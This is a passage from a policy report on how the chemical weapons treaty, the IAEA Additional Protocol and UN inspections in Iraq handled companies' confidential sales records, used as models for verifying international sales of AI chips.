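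2. The UK national authority, an office in the energy ministry, combines these figures with other companies'. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only nine made full Schedule 2 declarations in 2025, while 253 reported smaller amounts for the national totals.
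3. Within 90 days of the end of the year, the office sends the OPCW a declaration for each site, along with national totals for each chemical. The totals show how much Britain imported from and exported to each country.
4. The OPCW checks the declaration and may inspect the plant. It must give at least 48 hours' notice, can normally stay no more than 96 hours, and may make no more than two routine visits a year.

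Britain sends its declarations through the OPCW's secure electronic system. A state that does not use this system should have an accredited official deliver confidential files by hand. In its *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), the OPCW asks states not to send them by email, post or courier.

### What does a Schedule 2 declaration contain?

The required contents are in Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

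| Subject | What the declaration must include |
|---|---|
| Site | Name, owner or operator, address and number of declared plants |
| Each plant | Name, operator, building, main activities, production capacity, and whether it handles only the declared chemical |
| Each chemical | Chemical and trade names, structural formula and registry number |
| Past year | Amounts produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported |
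| Coming year | Amounts the site expects to produce, process or consume, and when |
| Use on site | Types of product |
| Sales within the country | Whether the chemical went to other industry, a trader or another destination, and the final product types if possible |
| Direct exports | Countries involved |

The British company would report that it sold thiodiglycol to other companies for making ink and exported some to Germany. It would not name the ink makers or the German importer, and it would not have to say how much each bought.

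The OPCW can manage without sellers' customer lists because large users have to declare themselves. A German factory that consumed more than a tonne of thiodiglycol would file its own declaration through the German government. But if the factory didn't file one, the OPCW would have no list of its British supplier's customers to check.

The national totals provide a partial check. If Britain reported exporting 15 tonnes to Germany and Germany reported importing nine, the OPCW would know that six tonnes were unexplained, but not which German company to ask about. The two national authorities would have to ask their own companies about the difference.

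Mismatches like this are a regular problem. According to the WTO, one cause was that states understood "import" and "export" differently, so in 2008 the convention's members agreed to define both terms, for these declarations, by the physical movement of the chemical. The OPCW (2025) reported that officials from 16 countries were still comparing ways to resolve mismatches at a workshop in Madrid in October 2024.

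A chip agreement should copy the 2008 definition. That definition would have prevented the confusion over Singapore, because Nvidia billed far more chips to Singapore than it shipped there.

The treaty does require states to name the recipient of every international transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, the most dangerous category. In *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (2001), the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) therefore told American exporters to supply the recipient's name and street address. These transfers are rare, and Britain took part in only one in 2025.

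For its first three years, the Chemical Weapons Convention also required non-member states that bought Schedule 2 chemicals to give the exporting state a certificate naming the end users. After that, it banned trade in these chemicals with non-members.

### What can inspectors read at the plant?

Inspectors may see more than the declaration contains. Part VII gives them access to records, "as appropriate", to confirm that the plant's production matches its declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical. At the British plant, they might want delivery notes showing that the 25 tonnes went to ink makers, and those notes would name the buyers.

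The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW 2017) lists "a detailed list of customers, and individual quantities sold to them" among its examples of the most sensitive information. It allows a company to keep such records at the plant, where inspectors can read them during a visit but not take them away. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance with the Convention.

An agreement between the OPCW and the inspected state can set rules for each plant in advance, including which records inspectors may read and where the company will store them. It is due within 90 days of the first inspection, unless both sides decide they don't need one.

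Reading customer names on site works well for checking whether one plant diverted its chemicals. It works less well for finding undeclared chips, because the inspector has to compare the seller's list with another state's declaration. Either the list would have to leave Nvidia's office or someone would have to bring the declaration there.

### Who decides what is confidential?

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, sets the basic rules. It limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs to do its work on time, and requires it to specify that information as precisely as possible.

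The state that supplies the data decides whether it is confidential. The OPCW's director-general can also classify information if a leak could reasonably be expected to harm that state or the treaty's operation. A company cannot classify its own data and must ask its government to protect it.

States can mark each entry on a declaration form separately. The policy has three levels of confidentiality:

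| Level | Harm a leak could do | Examples | Which OPCW staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine confidential letters | Those who need it for their work |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, general information about sales and costs | Those whose specific duties require it |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Chemical samples, site plans, customer lists | As above, with written permission in each case |

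A state can classify a declaration at any of these levels, depending on how sensitive it considers the contents. If the state leaves the mark blank, the OPCW normally treats the entry as unclassified. Even then, the public cannot see it without the state's consent. In 2024 the OPCW introduced the label "OPCW Official" for all unclassified material, according to Melono's 2024 *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*.

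Seniority alone does not entitle anyone at the OPCW to read confidential data. The organisation records who opens each file and must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to read confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the Confidentiality Annex forbids them to reveal secrets even after they leave. As far as possible, the OPCW stores data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it concerns.

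These limits apply to the OPCW's staff. Member governments have a separate right to information so that they can check whether the others are keeping their promises. Under the Confidentiality Annex, they should routinely receive data that includes annual declarations. Part VII describes a narrower set of data that they can request, which covers the names, locations and activities of plants and the chemicals they handle, but not quantities or sales. Marking information as highly protected does not allow a state to withhold it from members entitled to receive it.

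This would be a serious problem if chip declarations included customers' names. Under the same rules, the Chinese government might receive Nvidia's customer list, and the American government Huawei's, even without a leak. A chip agreement that used names would have to let inspectors read the names while keeping them from other member governments.

Confidential information can go outside the OPCW and its member governments, for example to a court or another international organisation, only if the state concerned consents or the OPCW's governing bodies approve. Those bodies must be satisfied that the recipient needs it for a purpose connected with the treaty. The director-general is supposed to get the state's written consent before proposing a release, but the state may not withhold consent to avoid its own obligations. Neither procedure requires anyone to ask the company.

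### What happens after a leak?

The director-general must open an investigation if a member state alleges a leak, or if there is enough evidence that somebody broke the confidentiality rules. Investigators can interview staff, and the director-general can suspend a suspect during the investigation. If the investigation takes longer than three months, the director-general must report on its progress.

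An OPCW employee who leaks confidential company data faces disciplinary action. A former employee who does so can lose benefits and be barred from working for the OPCW again. Staff normally have immunity from prosecution, but the director-general can waive it for a serious breach so that a national court can try the person.

The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so American law lets a company claim compensation from the US government instead.

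If a state and the OPCW disagree about a breach of confidentiality, the case goes to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each of five regions. Two states can also bring it a dispute, but a company cannot bring a case. The commission tries to mediate first, and its recommendations are binding only if two states have agreed to accept its decision.

The commission seems never to have handled a real dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had called on the commission since its creation in 1997. In 2024 its members were still practising on an invented dispute, and Melono, then the OPCW's deputy director-general, spoke of what they would do "if called upon".

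This record is encouraging but proves little. A company that lost a contract because of a leak might never find out why, and its government might prefer to settle the matter quietly.

The best-known breach of the OPCW's confidentiality rules involved a weapons investigation, not company secrets. In February 2020 an OPCW investigation found that two former inspectors had broken the rules in connection with the inquiry into a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. One of them, Ian Henderson, had disagreed with the official findings. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an article sympathetic to Henderson, quotes a memo in which he complained of being excluded from the work. Secrecy agreements may be least effective with employees who believe their employer is hiding the truth.

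Spies have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. A body that held records of the world's AI chip orders would be at least as attractive a target.

### Why did the chemical industry accept this?

Chemical companies helped design the system. The main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised negotiators from the 1980s, and in 1989 industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban at a conference in Canberra. Companies did not want the public to associate them with chemical weapons, and taking part let them influence how inspections would work.

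Governments also held trial inspections at working plants before they finished the treaty. The first American one took place in 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. These trials let companies find out what inspectors needed to see and what could stay covered.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, took the risk of industrial espionage seriously in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry* (1993), because a chemical sample or a look at the equipment can reveal how a company makes a product. It also considered safeguards, chiefly managed access, which lets a company cover equipment or restrict access to documents as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

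The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to support the treaty. Because it would ban trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, American companies stood to lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that as much as $600 million a year in exports was at risk, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The Senate did so in April 1997.

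A ban on selling chips to non-members would put similar pressure on Nvidia if its own government hesitated to join. Chipmakers could also run trial inspections before an agreement existed, such as by letting outside inspectors check a set of old orders. But they would be risking the names of their customers, which inspectors might need to see, while chemical companies mostly wanted to protect their recipes, which inspectors did not need.

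### How did the United States put the treaty into law?

The treaty took effect on 29 April 1997, and members' first industry declarations were due 30 days later. The United States submitted its own in 2000, about three years late.

Congress was the main cause of the delay. The government could not make companies report without a law, and lawmakers attached an early version to a bill on sanctions against companies that helped Iran's missile programme. President Bill Clinton vetoed that bill in June 1998. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act that October, and the Commerce Department then took until December 1999 to publish its rules.

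While the United States delayed, the OPCW inspected other countries' plants. Britain received eight Schedule 2 inspections in 1998 and 1999, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. European governments resented that their companies' American competitors were not inspected. A chip agreement could avoid this by requiring each member to pass its reporting law before the agreement takes effect.

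The 1998 Act and the rules made under it cover these points:

- **Reporting.** Companies must keep records and report to the Commerce Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 CFR Part 713* has separate sections for Schedule 2 plants and for imports and exports, so a trader that has no factory may still have to report.
- **Warrants.** If a company refuses to admit inspectors for a routine visit, the government must get an administrative warrant, for which it has to show that the visit follows the treaty's normal selection rules. For a challenge inspection, which another member state demands because it suspects cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
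- **Public requests.** Officials may not release companies' confidential information under the Freedom of Information Act.
- **Leaks.** Sanctions can apply to foreign companies that knowingly helped with a leak, as well as to the inspector responsible. The United States must also refuse entry to foreigners who trade in leaked information, and to the senior officers and controlling owners of companies involved.

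The Act also closes some company records to inspectors, including most sales data other than shipments.

Under the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it, but an American judge might find the evidence too weak for a criminal warrant. The treaty partly allows for this conflict by letting a state take account of its constitutional limits on searches. The Act goes further and lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception that critics say the treaty does not permit. Nobody has tested these rules, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

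The penalties for using leaked data would protect chipmakers unevenly. A foreign company that sells to Americans would have a strong reason not to use Nvidia's customer list. Huawei would have less to lose, since it is already under American sanctions. The penalties would not apply to AMD because it is American, so Nvidia would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law against AMD.

### How well does the comparison hold?

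AI chips would in some ways be easier to monitor than chemicals. The OPCW oversees thousands of plants, while a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. Inspectors could get to know each company well, and reporting would cost a company of Nvidia's size very little.

Because so few companies sell AI chips, their data is also harder to disguise. Britain can combine many companies' figures into one total for a chemical, but a total for American exports of AI chips would mostly consist of Nvidia's sales. Grouping buyers into broad categories would protect customers better, but if a country had only one large data-centre company, the figures would still reveal roughly what that company had bought.

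Chipmakers would also have to report sales sooner than chemical plants do. A plant that sells a Schedule 2 chemical in January need not declare the amount until the end of March the following year, almost 15 months later. A hidden cluster could exceed the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty well before then. But more recent data would also be more sensitive.

The biggest difference is that chip inspectors would need to know who has the chips. In the earlier hypothetical example, sellers had recorded 10,000 more AI chips than a country declared. A declaration like the one for Schedule 2 chemicals would reveal the gap if it counted physical shipments and gave the quantity sent to each country. It would not reveal who had the missing chips, so inspectors would have to ask the country's government, which might be hiding them.

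Syria shows the risk of relying on such a government. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never confirm that its declaration was complete. The OPCW now says that the former Syrian authorities continually tried to mislead it.

Sellers' records can help in such a case. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that its own files showed British companies had exported several hundred tonnes of chemicals to Syria in the 1980s, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. The exports were legal at the time and predated the treaty. Britain found them only after Syria had admitted to having chemical weapons.

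## How does the IAEA Additional Protocol protect company data?

The IAEA, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, receives more revealing trade data than the OPCW does. Under the Additional Protocol, governments tell the agency where each exported item of sensitive nuclear equipment will be used, which often reveals the buyer. Companies report little else about their trade, and inspectors may read equipment makers' records only to settle a particular question.

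### Why ordinary safeguards were not enough

Before the 1991 Gulf War, estimates suggested that Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a nuclear bomb. Afterwards, David Kay of the IAEA told the US Senate that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months away. Iraq had even put secret installations at Tuwaitha, a research centre where the IAEA was already inspecting a reactor (Hirsch 2004, *The IAEA Additional Protocol*).

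Inspectors missed them because ordinary safeguards mostly cover nuclear material in places the state has declared. The IAEA could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere but had almost never done so.

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. Each state concludes its own version, and more than 140 now have one in force. A protocol requires the state to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places. The biggest change for companies is that it covers factories with no nuclear material, such as workshops that make parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had such a workshop at a company named Kalaye Electric. Without a protocol in force, Iran did not have to declare the workshop, and inspectors could not take samples there until August 2003.

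### What companies report through their governments

Companies give their data to their own government, which sends a declaration to the IAEA. Two parts of Article 2 concern trade and manufacturing.

Article 2.a(iv) covers factories that carry out any of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes. For each factory, the state must give "a description of the scale of operations". The state does not have to report how much the factory produced or who bought the output.

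Article 2.a(ix) requires the state to report, for each export of listed equipment and materials, "the identity, quantity, location of intended use in the receiving State and date". "Identity" means what the item is. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a study for the US Department of Energy, shows that earlier drafts spelled this out. If the IAEA asks, the importing state must confirm what the exporting state reported.

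Export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, according to the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), the version for 13 European Union countries. The importing state has another 60 days to answer a question. An item exported on 1 January would appear in a report by the end of May, far sooner than under the chemical treaty. States update their descriptions of factories once a year.

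The reports go to the IAEA, not to every member government. The standard safeguards agreement, whose rules also apply to the protocol, forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, though it may give specific information to its Board of Governors. The board consists of 35 governments, so secrecy is not complete, but this arrangement would suit chipmakers better than that of the OPCW, which routinely shares declarations among its members.

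### Would the place of use be enough for chips?

A chemical declaration lists only the country that received an export. A declaration under the Additional Protocol comes much closer to identifying the customer, because few sites use uranium enrichment equipment and everyone in the field knows who runs them.

Suppose Nvidia exported 20,000 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. Under a rule like the Additional Protocol's, the United States would report the model, quantity, address and date. Inspectors could compare this report with Malaysia's declaration for the same address without learning the price or the name on the invoice.

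If only 15,000 of the 20,000 chips were at the address, inspectors might need the buyer's name to trace the other 5,000, because many data centres rent space to several companies. The exporter may also have been given a false address. Asking Malaysia to confirm that the chips had arrived would help, because a government that was hiding them would have to either admit their arrival or tell a lie that inspectors could check against shipping papers.

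A bigger gap in the nuclear rule is that it covers only exports. The European version covers only exports that leave the EU, so a sale from Germany to France does not count. In 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements also report domestic production and stocks of sensitive equipment, but Canada objected to reporting production, the United States objected to reporting either, and Japan opposed the whole proposal. A chip agreement that copied the final text would not cover American companies' sales to American data centres or Huawei's sales inside China.

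Still, governments could begin reporting chip exports voluntarily before they agree on a treaty. The protocol's reporting rule developed this way. In 1993 the IAEA's board endorsed a voluntary system for reporting exports, and the protocol later made the reports compulsory, using the same list of goods.

That list would need regular changes, since Nvidia releases new chips about once a year. The IAEA's board can amend the nuclear lists on the advice of a group of experts open to all members, and four months later the change binds every state with a protocol. The expert group was a compromise after Belgium and Spain objected to letting the board decide alone, because they did not always have a seat on it.

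Negotiators also had trouble with materials that have many ordinary uses. They left tritium, beryllium and boron-10 off the manufacturing list, though the chairman encouraged states to report them voluntarily. Negotiators of a chip agreement would have a similar argument over gaming cards, which can run AI models but are bought by millions of people whose activities are irrelevant to inspectors.

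### What did Germany and Japan want?

Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so the Additional Protocol would apply to them in full. They worried about giving away secrets and bearing burdens that competitors in nuclear-weapon states would escape. These concerns predated the protocol. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), an American offer to accept ordinary safeguards voluntarily had been critical to persuading both countries to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

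An IAEA committee negotiated the protocol between July 1996 and April 1997. The summary records that Rosenthal and colleagues studied leave out private talks, but they show what the two countries asked for:

| Subject | What they asked for | What the protocol contains |
|---|---|---|
| Factories' output | Germany wanted rough estimates instead of production statistics | Only the "scale of operations" |
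| Imports | Germany wanted no reports | The importing state confirms an export if asked |
| Notice of a visit | Both wanted at least 24 hours everywhere | 24 hours, but two hours or less for buildings on a nuclear site where inspectors are already working |
| Limits on what inspectors see | Germany wanted to protect centrifuge technology and all classified information | Protection for centrifuge technology and commercial secrets, but not for everything a state calls classified |
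| Secrecy at the IAEA | Japan wanted detailed rules, as in the chemical treaty; Germany wanted states to treat leaks as breaches of their own law | The IAEA must have detailed rules, but states need not punish leaks |
| Nuclear-weapon states | Both wanted them to accept obligations in parallel | Each nuclear-weapon state chooses which measures to accept |

The argument about output is the most relevant to chipmakers. The IAEA's staff wanted each factory's annual production and capacity. The United States agreed, arguing that a factory that appeared to produce far less than it could might be hiding some of its output. Belgium replied that companies would be reluctant to reveal actual production for commercial reasons, and Brazil wanted states to be able to withhold the figures. The chairman then proposed the phrase "scale of operations", and nobody discussed what it meant. Rosenthal and colleagues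 conclude that the committee agreed only that the data need not be precise.

Nuclear inspectors can tolerate vague figures because a factory's output is only one of many clues, which also include traces of uranium. Chips leave no such traces, so a statement that TSMC makes them on a large scale would not help an inspector find 10,000 missing chips.

### When can inspectors read a company's records?

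Article 6 allows inspectors to examine "safeguards relevant production and shipping records" at a factory that makes listed equipment. It also applies where imported equipment is in use, if the importing state has identified the place in confirming an export. Shipping records would normally show where the goods went, so inspectors on site may learn customers' names that the state did not have to declare.

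But inspectors cannot simply turn up and read them. Suppose a German company reported exporting ten centrifuge parts and the importing state confirmed only six. The IAEA would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It would give Germany a chance to explain the difference. It could skip this step before asking for access only if it thought a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.
2. If the explanation did not settle the matter, it could ask to visit the factory, giving at least 24 hours' written notice of its reasons and of what inspectors would do there.
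3. If Germany could not provide access, it would have to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. Hirsch explains that the drafters meant this exception for conflicts with a state's fundamental law, such as constitutional protection of private property.
4. Inspectors could read the relevant records and look around, subject to any limits Germany had requested to protect secrets.

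The IAEA also may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify what states declare under the protocol. That restriction would suit companies, but it could severely weaken a chip agreement, in which inspectors would routinely compare sellers' records with states' declarations. A chip agreement would need to allow these regular comparisons, but it could still require inspectors to have a specific question before visiting a company's offices.

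A chip agreement modelled on the protocol would also have to change the list of places inspectors can visit. The protocol lets them read records where companies make or use equipment. A company that only buys and sells equipment is not on the list as such, even if the state reports its exports. With the same list, chip inspectors could visit TSMC's factories and a customer's data centre, but perhaps not the companies whose records connect the two, such as distributors, resellers and even Nvidia, which designs chips but outsources manufacturing.

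### How managed access works

Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information", to meet safety or physical security needs, or to stop the spread of weapons technology. A company has to persuade its government to make the request. Germany wanted managed access to be mandatory, but the IAEA's staff thought it inappropriate to force it on states that did not want it.

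The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but the limits protecting it must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is at the inspected location. The negotiators understood that the IAEA would decide what is necessary. Greece proposed writing this into the article, but the chairman thought it unnecessary because everyone already agreed.

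In principle, this division of authority would work for chips. Nvidia could have its prices hidden, and inspectors could insist on seeing quantities and addresses. But the usual methods would need adapting. Hirsch's examples are shrouding equipment and turning off computers, which work when inspectors have come to look at a machine and the secret is on a nearby screen. At Nvidia's offices, the records inspectors need to see would also contain the secrets. Somebody would have to prepare a copy without the confidential columns, and inspectors would need a way to check that no entries had been left out.

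A state may, but need not, name in its declaration the places where it expects to want managed access. South Africa called it impractical to specify limits on access in advance for every building, but IAEA staff said that states had done so easily in field trials and that it had helped avoid surprises. A chipmaker's order system rarely changes as much as a research site does, so its government could probably settle the arrangements years before inspectors visited.

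### Has the IAEA kept companies' secrets?

Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include rules for handling information, terms of employment for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The board approves and periodically reviews the regime. The article leaves out the details because the IAEA's staff wanted to be able to keep improving them.

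Negotiators discussed stronger measures. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to oversee the rules, and Spain wanted the text to set out the IAEA's responsibility if it failed to keep a secret. Brazil pointed out that it would be hard to prosecute inspectors who revealed secrets after leaving their jobs. None of this made it into the article, so its written protections are weaker than the chemical treaty's.

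The IAEA's record with commercial secrets nevertheless seems good. Spain said in 1996 that there had never been a problem with confidentiality, and Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no violation as of 2010. But as with the OPCW, a company might not find out that it had lost a contract because of a leak.

Most complaints about confidentiality have come from governments. Iran has long accused the IAEA of leaking confidential information and helping Iran's enemies, which the agency denies. Journalists often obtain restricted reports on Iran within hours, but the IAEA sends these reports to many governments, so the leaks may not come from its own staff.

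Theft may be a greater danger than indiscreet inspectors. In 2012 hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the IAEA. The agency said that the data came from an old server it had already shut down, and that it did not believe the hackers had taken sensitive information about inspections. In 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. A state hiding chips would have a similar reason to steal inspectors' files, since they would show which sales the inspectors knew about.

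### Why the United States joined, and what it left out

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) do not have to accept the protocol. During the negotiations, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the text because it would not bind the United States. President Bill Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures as fully as possible at home, according to Hirsch.

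The five nuclear-weapon states announced their plans for applying the protocol when the IAEA board met in May 1997. The United States accepted the whole protocol except where it touched on national security. Britain and France accepted measures connected with non-nuclear-weapon states, including visits by inspectors. Russia and China made similar offers but without the visits.

The United States signed its version of the Additional Protocol in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, and it took effect in 2009, after Congress passed a law to carry it out. American industry showed little alarm. The Commerce Department received two comments on its planned requirements. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, expected no significant burden, and the US Enrichment Corporation thought it was too early to judge the effect on business secrets.

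One reason may be that inspections were rare. From 1980 to 2004, the IAEA carried out only 18 inspections in the United States, although more than 250 facilities were eligible, and the US government had requested every inspection since 1993. Chipmakers could not expect so few inspections under an AI agreement.

The United States may exclude any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides what qualifies. It told the IAEA that it would make "full and repeated use" of this right. The exclusion does little harm to nuclear inspections, because the IAEA is not looking for nuclear weapons in a country already known to have them. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations said that there is little for the IAEA to discover there.

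An AI agreement would be different, because inspectors would most need to check the United States and China. If either could exempt a sale from inspection by citing national security, it could hide any number of chips. Both would probably demand some protection for chips bought by their armed forces and intelligence agencies. One compromise would let them hide the buyer's name and which building holds the chips, but not the number of chips.

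The Senate also attached an understanding about leaks. If the president determines that an IAEA employee deliberately disclosed a company's confidential information and caused it a financial loss, the president must tell Congress within 30 days. This gives the company much less than the right to compensation Congress created for leaks by OPCW inspectors.

### Which records does American law close to inspectors?

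A company in the United States receives written notice of each visit, including its purpose and the inspectors' names. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access*, section 8122 of title 22, then lists the records that an inspection may not cover "unless required by the Additional Protocol":

- financial data, other than production data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
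- pricing data
- personnel data
- patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or workplace-safety rules
- research data

The exceptions for production and shipment data match the records that Article 6 lets inspectors read. Where the protocol requires more, it also overrides the list.

Applied to Nvidia, the same list would probably work like this:

| Record | Could inspectors read it? | Reason |
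|---|---|---|
| Air waybill or delivery receipt | Yes | Shipment data |
| Number of chips that TSMC made for Nvidia | Yes | Production data |
| Order that Nvidia has not yet shipped | No | Sales data |
| Price on an invoice | No | Pricing data |
| Customer's payment | No | Financial data |
| Check on the end user | Unclear | Part of the sale, but it may say where the chips will go |
| Plans for a future chip | No | Research data |

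The list is a very good starting point for chipmakers. It leaves out prices and future orders, but inspectors could still count the chips Nvidia had shipped and see where they first went.

Inspectors might not be able to follow the chips past the first recipient. If Nvidia sent 8,000 chips to a server builder in Taiwan, the air waybill would name the server builder. The company that finally received the servers might appear only in the order or the end-user check. Section 8122 does not define "shipment data" or mention end users, so a chipmaker's lawyer could argue that everything except the waybill was sales data.

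Closing the payment records would also remove a useful test for forgery. A smuggler can easily print a false delivery receipt, but it is harder to fake a bank transfer from a customer that does not exist. Inspectors might not need to see the amount if an auditor could confirm that the company named on the receipt had paid for the goods.

Treaty drafters could easily fix both problems. Because the protocol's requirements override the American list, a chip agreement could keep the list and state that inspectors may read end-user checks and confirm who paid. If the agreement left this vague, the outcome under the domestic law would probably favour the companies.

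### Reports of suspicious enquiries

Some of the most useful evidence concerns sales that never happened, so it would not appear in export reports or shipping records. In 2004 the world learned that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, partly by ordering components from ordinary companies. The IAEA then set up a small unit to study secret nuclear trade. The unit asks companies, with their governments' agreement, to voluntarily report suspicious enquiries, such as one from an unknown trading firm that wants specialised pumps but can't explain what they are for.

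One enquiry proves little, and each supplier would see only the enquiries it received. But if the same firm approaches suppliers in several countries, the pattern may reveal what a state is trying to build. A company also gives up less by reporting an enquiry it turned down than by sharing its sales records, because it doesn't risk offending a profitable customer.

Chipmakers and server builders could do the same without waiting for a treaty, though confidentiality clauses and data-protection law would still apply. Inspectors could learn from the reports which buyers to look for in the shipping records. The reports would not help anyone count chips, and a dishonest reseller would not send any.

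## How did inspectors in Iraq obtain suppliers' records?

UN inspectors in Iraq used foreign companies' sales records to check what Iraq had declared, as inspectors would do with chipmakers' records under the chip proposals. In 1995 such records helped make Iraq admit to a biological weapons programme it had denied for four years. The inspectors kept suppliers' names out of their published reports because they feared companies would otherwise stop talking to them.

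After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. A new body, UNMOVIC, replaced UNSCOM in 1999 and inspected Iraq from November 2002 until the 2003 war.

Iraq had bought much of what it needed from foreign suppliers. UNMOVIC's *Iraq’s procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) counts more than 200 of them between the mid-1970s and 1990. Only some knew what Iraq wanted their goods for. Iraq often bought through chains of brokers and used false end-user certificates, much as chip smugglers do now.

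### The missing growth medium

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had biological weapons, only a military research programme with ten staff. In autumn 1994, inspectors tried to work out how much growth medium Iraq had acquired and what had happened to it, according to the FAS guide to Iraq's weapons. Growth medium is a nutrient material for growing bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, but a weapons factory needs it in bulk.

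That December UNSCOM wrote to a few governments to ask about biological sales to Iraq. Israel supplied documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq ten tons of medium, according to the news agency JTA, summarising a *New York Times* investigation. UNMOVIC describes another route, in which inspectors found original packaging in Iraq, used it to trace the supplier, and learned from the supplier which types Iraq had bought and how much of each. UNMOVIC does not name the supplier or any country that helped, so the two accounts may describe parts of the same investigation.

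One Iraqi purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tons in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), published that April, shows how badly the order fitted their needs:

| | What Iraq's hospitals used | What the office imported in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
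| Packaging | Usually 0.1 to 1 kg, because medium spoils quickly once opened | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |
| Types | Many | A few, not including those hospitals used most |

The order would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. Inspectors found 22 tons still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tons to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which made a one-off mistake even less likely.

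The import figures could not show what Iraq had done with the missing medium, but they forced Iraq to give an explanation that inspectors could check. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought these supplies to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents, though it denied putting them into weapons.

UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) attributes Iraq's admission to pressure from inspectors who had learned about the growth medium. Iraq also wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions, and had offered to discuss the biological programme if it saw progress towards that. The records made Iraq's denial very hard to believe, but they were probably not the only reason for the admission.

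Sales records played a smaller part in Iraq's next admission. In August Hussein Kamel, a general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to UNSCOM's next report under the same title (October 1995).

### Why inspectors did not show Iraq what they had

Between the two admissions, Iraq drafted a new declaration. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated the figures for agent production and growth medium to explain the missing tons. Iraq could do this because it knew roughly how many tons it had to account for.

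According to UNMOVIC, Iraq knew that inspectors had information from some of its suppliers, but not how much. In many cases it therefore volunteered information and identified suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

Chip inspectors would learn more if a state had to declare its chips before it saw the sellers' reports. A state that saw the reports first could declare exactly the chips listed in them and leave out any it had obtained secretly.

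### Where the records came from

At first, most information on Iraq's purchases came from the governments of supplier countries, whose cooperation varied. UNMOVIC reports that several important questions remained open because suppliers and their governments were unwilling to disclose how they had helped Iraq's weapons programmes. It does not say which ones. In April 1995 UNSCOM was still waiting for a number of countries to answer questions about missile purchases, and in January 1999 it was still waiting for several governments to reply about Iraq's foreign procurement (UNSCOM 1999).

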